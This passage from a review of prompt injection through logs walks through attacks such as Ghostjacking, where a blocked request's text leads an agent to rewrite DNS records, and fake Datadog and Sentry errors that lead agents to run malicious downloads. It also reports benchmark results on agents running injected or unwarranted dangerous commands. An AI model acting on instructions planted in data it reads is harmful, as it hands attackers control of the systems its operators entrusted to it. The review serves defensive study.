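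The same ambiguity affects agents that read information step by step. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% as the injected text moved later in the task. Part of the drop occurred because some agents finished before they reached the text, and they might have obeyed it in a longer task.

Store size alone does not explain the retrieval results. The disguised entry never reached the model when the store held 50 logs but always did when it held 100. Searching an unchanged store for the same question normally returns the same entries, so 250 runs of one condition may amount to a single test of retrieval. Wording the question differently could change a rate from 0% to 100%, or the reverse.

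The models also differed widely:

| Model | Average over nine conditions | Repeated entries, 50 logs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.4% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.8% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2.4% | 8% |

Phi-3 Mini looks safest on average, but it did worse than Llama and Gemma with repeated entries among 50 logs. Emerging Evaluations Project notes that a model may ignore an attacker's instructions because it is poor at following instructions in general, which would also make it a poor assistant to the analyst. Phi-3 Mini's low average may therefore not reflect any ability to recognise an attack.

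### Why the headline rates cannot be compared

The average success rate in *The blind sentinel* depends on which runs are included. It rises from 16.1% to 97% when only Qwen and Mistral are counted, and only the single and disguised entries among 10 logs. Because the same experiment can produce a figure well below or well above LogInject's 83.4%, the two papers' averages do not show that the LogInject attacks were five times as effective.

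Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for meaningfully comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, but both conditions apply equally to log injection.

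The two log studies estimate different quantities. LogInject covers four attacker goals, while *The blind sentinel* covers one, and putting an email address in a summary is a more specific goal than making an attack sound routine. The studies also differ in the wording of the injected text and in their mix of conditions. *The blind sentinel* gives equal weight to large stores, where the attack mostly failed. Leaving out the two conditions in which the search never returned the hostile entry raises its average only to 20.7%, while keeping just the three conditions with 10 logs raises it to 43.2%. The weak results in larger stores therefore explain more of the low average than failed retrieval does.

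Differences between the models probably matter too, but their effect is hard to predict. The small open models in *The blind sentinel* have a lower average than the production models in LogInject. Nguyen and colleagues found no simple relation between capability and resistance. In their tests, GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5 often treated the instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task.

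Pandey and Bhujang's average of 26.6% for an unprotected prompt is also hard to compare with the other two, because it includes the direct overrides that never changed a label.

Scoring is the other source of error. A fixed rule can check whether a summary contains an email address, but someone has to judge whether it plays down an attack. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same runs using a language model as judge and using automatic checks for concrete traces, such as altered files. The average attack success rate was 19.6% with the judge and 15.4% with the checks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was lower with the judge (3.2%) than with the checks (11.4%).

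Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of an imperfect judge as a formula. If a is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

measured rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. But the mix of successes marked as failures and failures marked as successes differs between the systems, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Using the same judge for both studies would therefore not guarantee a fair comparison.

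### What a reader can infer from one success rate

A high success rate shows a weakness in the system as tested. The chance that a real intrusion will go unnoticed also depends on what the analyst asks, how many logs the model reads and whether another tool raises an alert.

The drop from 60.4% to 13.6% in *The blind sentinel* is informative because the models, the question and the number of logs stayed the same while the attacker went from one hostile entry to several. The result still applies only to the texts used, and another way of repeating the instruction might work better.

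A low attack success rate may only mean that the test left out the attacks that work. Chang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna on 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, and none of the attacks succeeded. They then rewrote the cases so that the injected instruction stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an answer or action without adding a new action. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Injected text that gets a model to play down an intrusion in a log summary has two of these properties, because it stays on the analyst's topic and changes only the summary's content.

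Unfinished runs can also make a rate look low. Nguyen and colleagues report that their judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest score, 3.2%, but they warn against reading this as resistance because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short.

The success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. By the same arithmetic, LogInject's remaining 8.4% success rate would give an attacker a 58% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one text will probably stop similar ones, but sending ten more requests to a public web server takes almost no effort.

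## Attacks shown on commercial products: a log summariser and a firewall's record of blocked requests

Repeated, low-effort attempts matter only if injected text can pass through real logging software to a model that someone relies on. Security practitioners have tested this with Windows logon events, a Google feature that explains log entries, and a commercial firewall's record of blocked requests. They report far fewer attempts than the academic studies do, so any success rates are rough. The firewall demonstration did more than produce a misleading summary, because the agent could change the company's systems.

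### A failed logon with a false origin

SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, published two small demonstrations in September 2025 and the details of a third later. In each, a SpiderLabs consultant set up a chatbot to summarise logs for security analysts and gave it a log entry containing an instruction. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes instructions placed in the browser name or requested address of a web request, and in the username of a failed login over SSH, a protocol for remote access to servers. In its summaries, the chatbot replaced the sender's network address with a false one and did not mention the change.

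The third demonstration used event 4625, which Windows records when a logon fails. The event includes the submitted username and domain. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for a username. The consultant tried 30 characters, then 120 in each of the username and domain fields, and Windows recorded all 240 characters.

That left plenty of room for an instruction to name a different computer and network address as the source of the logon, and not to mention the change. The summary named a payroll workstation at a false address as the source, but gave the correct time, port and failure code. It shortened the username to "Administrator" and reported that no domain was specified, so none of the injected text appeared in the summary. It also recommended checking the false address for malicious activity, so an analyst who followed the advice would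 have investigated the wrong machine.

The consultant shows two successful results for web requests and one each for the SSH and Windows logons, but does not give the number of attempts or name the models. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. The injected texts were plain orders with no claim of authority. Orders never changed a label in Pandey and Bhujang's test, but those orders asked the model to call an attack benign, which is a bigger request than altering one detail of a summary. The models may also have been different.

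This falsehood is easy to prevent because the event still contains the true address and computer name, which the software could copy into the summary without using the model. It could not protect the prose explanation this way.

Before publishing the Windows case, the consultant reported the long username and domain fields to Microsoft. The Microsoft Security Response Center decided the issue did not meet its published threshold for immediate servicing. The chatbot was the consultant's own, so the decision concerned how Windows records failed logons, not any Microsoft AI product.

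A strict 20-character limit would have blocked the instruction used in the test, but an attacker could spread a longer text over several failed logons, as in Karanjai and colleagues' split attacks. A web request is easier to use because the HTTP standard sets no maximum length for the browser name. It also requires less access. The Windows test used SMB, a file-sharing protocol that organisations usually block from the internet, so an attacker would normally need access to the internal network first.

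### From a test chatbot to products in use

Matan (2025), a researcher at the security company Tenable, demonstrated a similar attack on a commercial product in *Read Between The Logs*. Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, has a feature called "Explain this log entry" that automatically places the entry in a prompt when a defender uses it. Matan put the injected text in the field of a web request that names the browser, so the text reached Gemini through the log.

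The feature explains one entry that the defender has selected, so the hostile text is not mixed in with a large batch of other entries, as it was in *The blind sentinel*.

Matan's attack and the SpiderLabs demonstrations each tested a few fields. A production SIEM may shorten, rename or discard fields as it takes in events, so a field that carries an instruction in one company's logs may lose it in another's. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, set out to map these differences in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster presented at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. The study catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tests whether text in each one reaches the agents and steers them.

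The published abstract contains no results, but it lists four effects that an attacker might seek: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, attacker-directed tool calls and denial of analysis. The false payroll workstation is an example of a decoy. Denial of analysis means preventing the agent from reaching any conclusion, which a test that counts only false "benign" labels would miss.

### How a blocked request changed a domain's records

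The start-up Tenet Security presented an attack it calls Ghostjacking at the same conference on 9 August 2026. The main version involves Cloudflare, which carries website traffic for its customers and filters out hostile requests with a web application firewall. The attack targeted a customer's DNS records, which browsers and mail servers use to find the address behind a domain name.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describe the sequence:

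1. Send. The attacker sends the website a request that the firewall will block. Its browser-name field contains text that imitates a security scanner's output and reports a fault in the domain's DNS records.
2. Block. The firewall refuses the request and copies its text word for word into the log.
3. Review. An analyst asks an agent to look through the blocked requests.
4. Misread. The agent fetches the log and treats the injected text as a genuine finding.
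5. Change. To "fix" the fault, the agent alters the A record, which holds the website's address, and adds a CNAME record, which makes one domain name an alias for another. The attacker can now receive the company's web and email traffic.
6. Report. The agent tells the analyst that the issue is resolved.

The firewall worked as intended throughout. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying "that block is what carries the attack in". An unblocked request might also leave its text in a log, but analysts have more reason to ask about blocked requests, so blocking a request makes the agent more likely to read its text.

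The demonstration used the agent built into Cursor, a code editor. The agent had two connections to Cloudflare through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. One let the agent read the customer's Cloudflare data, and the other let it change the customer's settings. With only the first, the agent could still have recommended the false repair but could not have carried it out.

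The attacker did not need a password or an account at the company. *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports Tenet's finding that endpoint protection, web firewalls and access controls all missed the activity. The agent was using permissions the company had given it. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that an attacker could also plant backdoors in the agent's configuration, memory or tools to keep access after the original log entry was gone.

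The firewall in this case protects a website, but alerts from a NIDS can carry the same kind of text. Although the rule's author writes the alert message, Suricata, for example, can attach details of the web request that triggered it, including the browser name. In *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), published by the research company IANS, faculty member Jeff Brown lists intrusion-detection alerts, phishing mailboxes and support tickets among the exposed sources. Tenet says the pattern also appears where Splunk, a widely used SIEM, is connected to a system that builds software.

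### What nine successes in ten can show

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked "9 times out of 10" against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.6. If that means ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. The result is strong evidence that the attack can work in this set-up, but it doesn't show whether the attack succeeds slightly more than half the time or almost every time.

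The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between models, agents or attack texts, and Tenet had refined its text. SecurityWeek reports that Tenet used one AI session to develop an attack on another, using the target's explanation of each refusal to find wording it would accept, until the attack succeeded. A refusal with an explanation gives an attacker much more information than Canale's adaptive attacker had, since that attacker learned only whether an alert had closed.

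An intruder would not normally see a company's agent refuse, but anyone can subscribe to a commercial model, practise on it privately, and then send the finished text once. This may help explain why Sonnet 4.6 did so much worse here than in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different tasks and included unfinished runs.

### Counting exposed organisations

Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. Much larger figures have also circulated:

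| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500 | Organisations that Tenet found with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up |
| More than 15,000 organisations | Tenet's extrapolation from 73 public items linked to the 48 |
| 42% of the Fortune 500, or about 210 companies | Cloudflare's customers, whether or not they use agents |
| More than 2,700 | Datadog keys that Tenet found exposed on the internet |

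A company that uses Cloudflare or Datadog, a service that monitors servers and applications, is vulnerable to the attack only if it has also connected an agent that reads the logs and can act on what it finds. Infosecurity Magazine opens its report by calling half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable, but its figures are for companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%). The six confirmed companies make up 1.2% of the Fortune 500. The true share could be well above that, because Tenet could find only organisations that had left public traces of their set-up.

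If the estimate of 15,000 is right, there are more than 300 undiscovered organisations for each one that Tenet found. Forkast, a news site, reports the estimate alongside a claim that 27% of the Fortune 1000 are exposed. Antipov notes that the 15,000 is an estimate of how common the configuration may be, not a count of confirmed break-ins. The 48 organisations that Tenet found are not confirmed break-ins either, since a susceptible configuration may still include an approval step that would stop the agent.

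Antipov gives 2,700 as the number of organisations with signs of the vulnerable Cloudflare configuration, but SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine give it as the number of exposed Datadog keys. The Datadog reading is more likely to be correct because the three reports agree.

### Fake error reports in Datadog and Sentry

In the Datadog version, the attacker sends a false error report and does not need to trigger a firewall. Websites that use Datadog include a key in their pages so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can copy that key to send a report. Tenet used a false report to plant an urgent alert that recommended a command as a made-up fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent ran the command, which downloaded and started a malicious program. Tenet obtained cloud credentials this way in its laboratory.

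Sentry, a service that collects software errors, accepts reports in a similar way through an address called a Data Source Name (DSN). *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Tenet found public DSNs for 2,388 organisations. The fake report again contains a false repair, but here it can pass through two agents. Seer, Sentry's agent, analyses the report and presents the repair as its own conclusion. A coding agent such as Cursor then receives Seer's analysis and runs the command.

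The second agent may never receive the attacker's original text. Even if Sentry labelled every outside report as untrusted, the label could disappear when Seer rewrote the report, and an injection filter that searches for the original wording would find nothing. Ye and colleagues showed that models can mistake hostile text for a trusted source's words because of its style. In the Sentry case the words do come from the trusted source, so a model that correctly identified the source of all its text could still run the command.

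Tenet had tested a simpler Sentry attack earlier in 2026 under the name Agentjacking. TechSpective (2026) reports that, in a controlled test, agents at more than 100 organisations acted on the planted error, including one at a company worth roughly $250 billion. Callahan gives a success rate of 85% across more than 100 organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) says only that Tenet tested more than 100 enterprise environments, so it is unclear how many organisations were tested and how many of their agents ran the command. The test is still stronger evidence about agents in everyday use than ten attempts in a laboratory.

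### What the vendors replied

Tenet reported its findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June 2026, starting with Sentry on 3 June. Deeba's *Agentjacking* reports that, according to Tenet, Sentry responded with a filter that blocks the specific text used in the test. A reworded attack would probably get past such a filter. Callahan reports that Sentry declined to make a deeper change to its platform, calling it "technically not defensible".

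SC Media quotes only Tenet on the other two companies, Cloudflare and Datadog. Tenet describes the problem as a design reality that the platforms "acknowledge cannot be closed at their end", and says the vendors fixed what they could before the talk. Cloudflare and Datadog may disagree.

There is a reasonable case for the platforms' position as Tenet describes it. Investigators need the exact text of a hostile request, and a firewall that rewrote it would damage the evidence. Sentry has to accept error reports from strangers' browsers because many errors happen there. The platforms could still do more to mark which fields outsiders wrote. Microsoft's decision on the logon events follows similar logic, since a log that preserves what a visitor typed is working as intended. However, the company keeping the log and the company supplying the agent can each consider the other responsible for fixing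 the weakness.

Anthropic did fix a separate flaw that Tenet found in Claude Desktop. A hostile document could supply an access token from the attacker's own environment, and the gateway that controls outgoing traffic accepted it, so data could leave the protected area. The gateway can reject a token that belongs to someone else, but there is no equally simple test for whether a sentence in a log is evidence or an instruction.

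Tenet has a commercial interest in the problem. Two former Cisco security researchers, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, publicly launched the company on 17 June 2026, two weeks after the first report to Sentry, with $6 million in seed funding. Its product simulates an agent's next moves and intervenes before a risky one. Tenet told SC Media that "the real fix is behavioral runtime control at the agent", which is what it sells. This is a reason to treat the larger exposure estimates and the proposed remedy with caution, although the attack's steps are specific enough for others to test.

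The company also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, for Cursor and Claude Code. It blocks outgoing network connections by default, requires a person to approve every command, stops commands from reading stored credentials and tells the agent to distrust the output of its tools. Blocking outgoing connections would prevent the malicious download in the Datadog and Sentry attacks. It would do less against the Cloudflare attack, where the harmful change travels over a connection the agent is supposed to use. Stopping that attack would require removing the agent's write permission or letting it only propose changes, which a person or a separate program would have to approve.

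Steve Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam, argues that security rules in a prompt are "still suggestions to the model". Churchill (2026) quotes him in *The firewall blocked the attack* and takes Tenet's nine successes in ten as proof that a firmer prompt would not help. But that figure comes from a single set-up, so it cannot show how much a better prompt would have helped. In Yao and colleagues' tests, detailed rules in the system message stopped most attacks of one type. Still, a company may not accept even a 1% chance of losing control of its domain when the attacker can try again.

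### Evidence of attacks outside demonstrations

No criminal use of Ghostjacking had been confirmed when the security company PointGuard AI reviewed the attack. The company's review, *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests and finds no verified damage to customers. PointGuard AI sells protection for agents too, so it had little reason to play down the danger.

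Some evidence suggests that attackers have tried to mislead AI analysis in other ways. In slides for the Black Hat Asia conference, Nakajima (2026) writes that injection attacks aimed at AI-based analysis "have been observed", citing the incident-response company Sygnia. The example on the slide is an instruction to a model to write a summary that ignores obvious signs of an intrusion, "in this case Mimikatz", a tool for stealing Windows passwords. The quoted phrase reads more like a tester's note than a criminal's instruction, so the example is weak evidence of a real attack.

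Nakajima also runs an experiment to test whether the threat is realistic for a SOC. In the scenario, the attacker already controls a Windows computer that investigators examine with Velociraptor, a forensic tool connected to an agent. Forensic tools often run with high privileges, so an attacker who misled the agent might reach other machines, including a Linux system on the same network. This attacker starts with far more access than someone sending requests to a public website.

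The lack of confirmed cases could mean that criminals have little need for the technique. An intruder who can steal a password may not bother to write injected text for an agent that the company might not use. But successful attacks would also be hard to notice. A false summary looks like any other, and a DNS change made through an authorised account looks like routine maintenance until someone checks where the traffic goes.

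OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranked prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications. Churchill reports that the 2026 edition moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. The term covers systems with more permissions or independence than their task requires, such as an agent that reviews blocked requests but can also rewrite DNS records. The rankings reflect the contributors' judgement of risk rather than a count of incidents, so a risk can rank high even if few attacks are known.

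The demonstrations do not show how often outsiders attempt these attacks, but SOCs could make a first estimate by searching their old logs for text addressed to a language model. Hostile requests stay in the log whether or not an agent later obeys them, so the search would reveal some attempts, including failed ones. A simple search would miss encoded or split instructions and would also turn up researchers' tests.

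## Eight models and four filters tested on injected cloud logs

Tenet's demonstrations used a few agents and a small number of attempts. *LogJack* is a larger test of the same kind of agent, one that reads logs and can run commands. Its author, Harsh Shah, works at Amazon but did the study independently. In April 2026, Shah gave the same attack texts to eight models and four injection filters.

The logs come from cloud operations, not intrusion detection. They record application errors, failed software builds and changes to cloud accounts, and engineers read them to find out why something broke. Some findings should still apply to intrusion logs. Both kinds of log surround an outsider's text with timestamps, severity levels and service names, so a filter that misses injected text in one is likely to miss it in the other. A model that acts on any recommendation in a cloud log may well do the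 same with a firewall log. The success rates will probably differ, because a recommended repair can be legitimate in an error report but looks out of place in a browser-name field, and an agent investigating intrusions has more reason to expect hostile text.

### Attack texts, harmless controls and three prompts

The benchmark has 32 attack texts and 10 harmless controls, which Shah placed among realistic log content in Amazon's cloud service. The attacks try to gain permissions, steal data, change settings, create new resources or run a program of the attacker's choice. Shah wrote the attacks by hand at three levels of disguise. Obvious texts announce an override. Disguised texts look like routine repair advice and cite a made-up procedure number. Obfuscated texts split a command across lines or place it inside structured data.

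Shah assumes that any user who can trigger an error can plant these texts. This assumption fits application logs best. Other texts in the benchmark are whole incident reports or software build output. An attacker would probably need influence over a software component or the build system to write those.

The agent had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so a command the agent "ran" is one it tried to run. Each trial ended at the first dangerous command or after eight turns.

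Shah used three system prompts. The active prompt describes an assistant that investigates and fixes problems. The passive prompt adds an instruction to report findings without executing any fixes. The encouraged prompt instructs the agent to carry out any fix it identifies. Shah tested each model on each text five times under each prompt, for a total of 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model per prompt.

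### How often the models ran the injected command

| Model | Ran the injected command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Ran the injected command when told not to execute fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% | 2% |
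| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for agents told not to execute fixes come from the passive prompt. All the others come from the active prompt.

The first column is a strict measure, because it counts a trial only if the agent's first dangerous command matches the attacker's exactly. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a text as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system. That trial counts only in the second column. The second column is too broad, because it includes every command that matches a list of risky patterns, some of which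 may have been reasonable repairs. The share of trials in which the attack affected the agent's commands probably lies between the two.

Disguised injections worked better than obvious ones, as they did in Pandey and Bhujang's test. GPT-4o resisted one text with an obvious override in all five trials but ran the command from a text with a made-up procedure number in all five. Devstral 2 also ran that type of command in all five trials, giving the reason that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

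Shah's 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4.6 has an upper limit of 2.3%, calculated as if all 160 trials were independent. Those trials tested 32 texts five times each, and when a model gives the same response to a text every time, five trials provide little more information than one. Counting each text once raises the upper limit to about 11%.

Telling the agent not to execute fixes worked well for every model except Llama, even though the agents still had the tools to run commands. With this instruction, Llama ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs but still ran the injected command in 30% of attack trials, so the injected text seems to have overridden the instruction. Even an agent that obeys the instruction can repeat the attacker's fix in its report, and an engineer may then run the command.

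The encouraged prompt had mixed effects on the six texts meant to run a program. GPT-4o complied in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 under the active prompt. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, a drop that Shah does not explain. The two Claude models did not comply under any prompt.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 115 of its 160 trials (71.9%) but ran a dangerous command in 31 (19.4%). None of these dangerous commands was the injected one. Shah describes them as investigation and repair commands that the model produced itself under the influence of the injected text, and concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities.

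Sonnet 4.6 may never have flagged an attack and run a dangerous command in the same trial. The two totals add up to 146, fewer than the 160 trials, so all 31 commands could have come from trials in which the model flagged nothing.

Comparing models better supports Shah's conclusion. Opus 4.6 flagged attacks more often than Sonnet 4.6 but ran the injected command in 8.8% of trials. GPT-4o and Devstral 2 each flagged about one attack in ten, yet GPT-4o ran the injected command more than three times as often. Gemini's edited command is a direct example, since the model recognised the attack and carried out part of it anyway. An agent may therefore have acted on an attack even when its answer warns about it.

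### Dangerous commands from harmless logs

Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of its 50 trials on harmless logs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 9. Some of these logs are reports on resolved incidents, which list repairs engineers have already made. Shah included these reports to see whether a model would repeat the repairs.

An injection filter cannot prevent this error, because the logs contain no injection. In a SOC, an agent might make a similar error after reading an old incident ticket that records how an analyst disabled an employee's account. If the agent repeated that step, it could lock the employee out again months after the investigation ended.

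Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless control logs (18%) than on the attack logs (15.6%), so its attack total is not evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 50 control trials, which suggests that something in the attack logs prompted the 31 it ran there. The cause could be the injected text or the incident described in the log, because the control logs describe different incidents from the attack logs. Running each attack log with and without its injected text would separate the two.

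### Why filters missed text they could recognise

Shah passed every tool result through the four filters and recorded what they flagged, without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attack texts, the one with the most explicit override. Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect tool results, so the test does not show whether it would have recognised the attacks there.

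The filters did catch the same texts when Shah submitted them without the log formatting. Shah calls the log's masking effect "contextual camouflage" and attributes it to developers training these classifiers mainly on blunt attacks, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. A short injected passage on its own looks much like those attacks. Inside a log, the surrounding timestamps, service names and error traces make the whole text look like ordinary operational data. Disguised attacks blend in further because real logs also contain repair advice.

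The experiment does not separate the effect of log formatting from the effect of length, since any long, harmless passage around an attack might lower a classifier's score. Placing the same attacks in ordinary prose of equal length would test this. Shah also gives no detection rates for the isolated texts, so it is unclear how much the filters' performance fell.

If the formatting is the cause, software could extract each message from its log entry and scan it alone. That would require more scans and would miss an instruction split across entries. The meaning-based layer in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* caught most injections in security alerts, so filters can work on log text.

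Shah reported the results to Google and Microsoft. Google replied that ways around its safety filters were "not in scope" for its reward programme, however serious they were.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 resisted one test and failed another

Sonnet 4.6 never ran the injected command in LogJack's 160 trials. Tenet's Ghostjacking test planted a false fault report in a firewall log, and SC Media reports that the attack worked about nine times in ten against Claude Code running the same model. Chance does not explain the gap, because even the more cautious upper limit for LogJack, 11%, is far below the lower limit for Tenet's result, 55%.

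Some of the difference may come from scoring. Tenet counted successful attacks on the domain, while LogJack's strict measure counts only exact copies of an injected command. If the false report left the agent to work out the DNS changes itself, LogJack would have recorded a dangerous command but no hijack. Sonnet 4.6's 19.4% may therefore be the fairer comparison, but it is still far lower than Tenet's figure.

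The wording of the attacks probably explains much of the rest. Shah fixed the texts in advance and used them on every model, so a text that Sonnet 4.6 recognised in the first trial was reused unchanged in the next four. Tenet used the target's refusals to find wording that the target would accept, though SecurityWeek does not say whether this process produced the text for the nine-in-ten test.

The agents also had different tools and system prompts. Neither Claude model ever downloaded and ran an unknown program in LogJack, but changing a DNS record through an authorised connection may look more routine.

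Other tests confirm that Sonnet 4.6 has no general immunity. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives rates for both Claude models in LogJack when they operated a computer's graphical interface or a web browser:

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| LogJack, injected command word for word | 0% | 8.8% |
| Computer use, one attempt, extended thinking | 12.0% | 17.8% |
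| Browser use, no safeguards | 55.4% | 80.4% |
| Browser use, with safeguards | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Ghostjacking, in Claude Code | About 90% | No figure |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 4.6 in every test with figures for both, though attack success rates varied widely between tests. The news site VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. In computer use without safeguards, the attacker had a 78.6% chance of at least one success against it within 200 attempts.

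### Results for newer models

Developers have since released successors to the models in LogJack, and they publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked across several models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

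According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a log assistant, and it means that about one attack in 35 succeeded. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, gives indirect failure rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure matches that model's 15-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, so Astra's may also cover 15 attempts, in which case it is not comparable with Sol's.

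Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be harder to attack, but not immune. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on it and describes itself as the only known benchmark with one.

Anthropic warns that tests with fixed attacks can create a false sense of security, so it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks. The card compares two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks.

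| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one between LogJack and Ghostjacking because the scenarios stay the same. The stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, and Opus 5 went from the second most resistant of the four models to the least. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist another.

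The stronger attacker had advantages an intruder would normally lack. Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test, and 200 failed attempts against a real company might attract attention. Anthropic treats the result as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday risk.

Unlike Amazon's filter in LogJack, the injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

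Anthropic has since released newer models. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

When a safety classifier detects possible misuse for hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. The older model answered about 64% of requests in the stronger Shade test, and all the successful attacks were among these. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself. A SOC's intrusion logs are full of attack commands, so they might trigger the same switch, and the older model would then process the hostile text.

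## Reworded reference texts in an IoT attack-analysis assistant

An injection filter looks for instructions, so it will miss a reference document that contains none but is slightly wrong. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) makes the same point about corrupted security tools, which pass a model plausible but false data. In November 2025, Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta tested a subtle form of this poisoning on an IoT assistant that uses a random forest to classify attacks and ChatGPT-5 Thinking to explain them and propose fixes. They assumed an attacker with write access to the knowledge base and changed a few words in its descriptions of attacks. These edits could not affect the random forest's labels, but the explanations and advice scored 6% to 13% lower.

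### The assistant and its data

Ikbarieh, Gupta and Mahalal (2025) built the assistant in *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* and tested it on two public datasets. The first, *Edge-IIoTset* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2022), comes from a laboratory network that includes industrial controllers and small computers, and uses 61 measurements selected from 1,176 candidates. The second, CICIoT2023 (Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023), covers 33 types of attack on a smart-home testbed of 105 devices.

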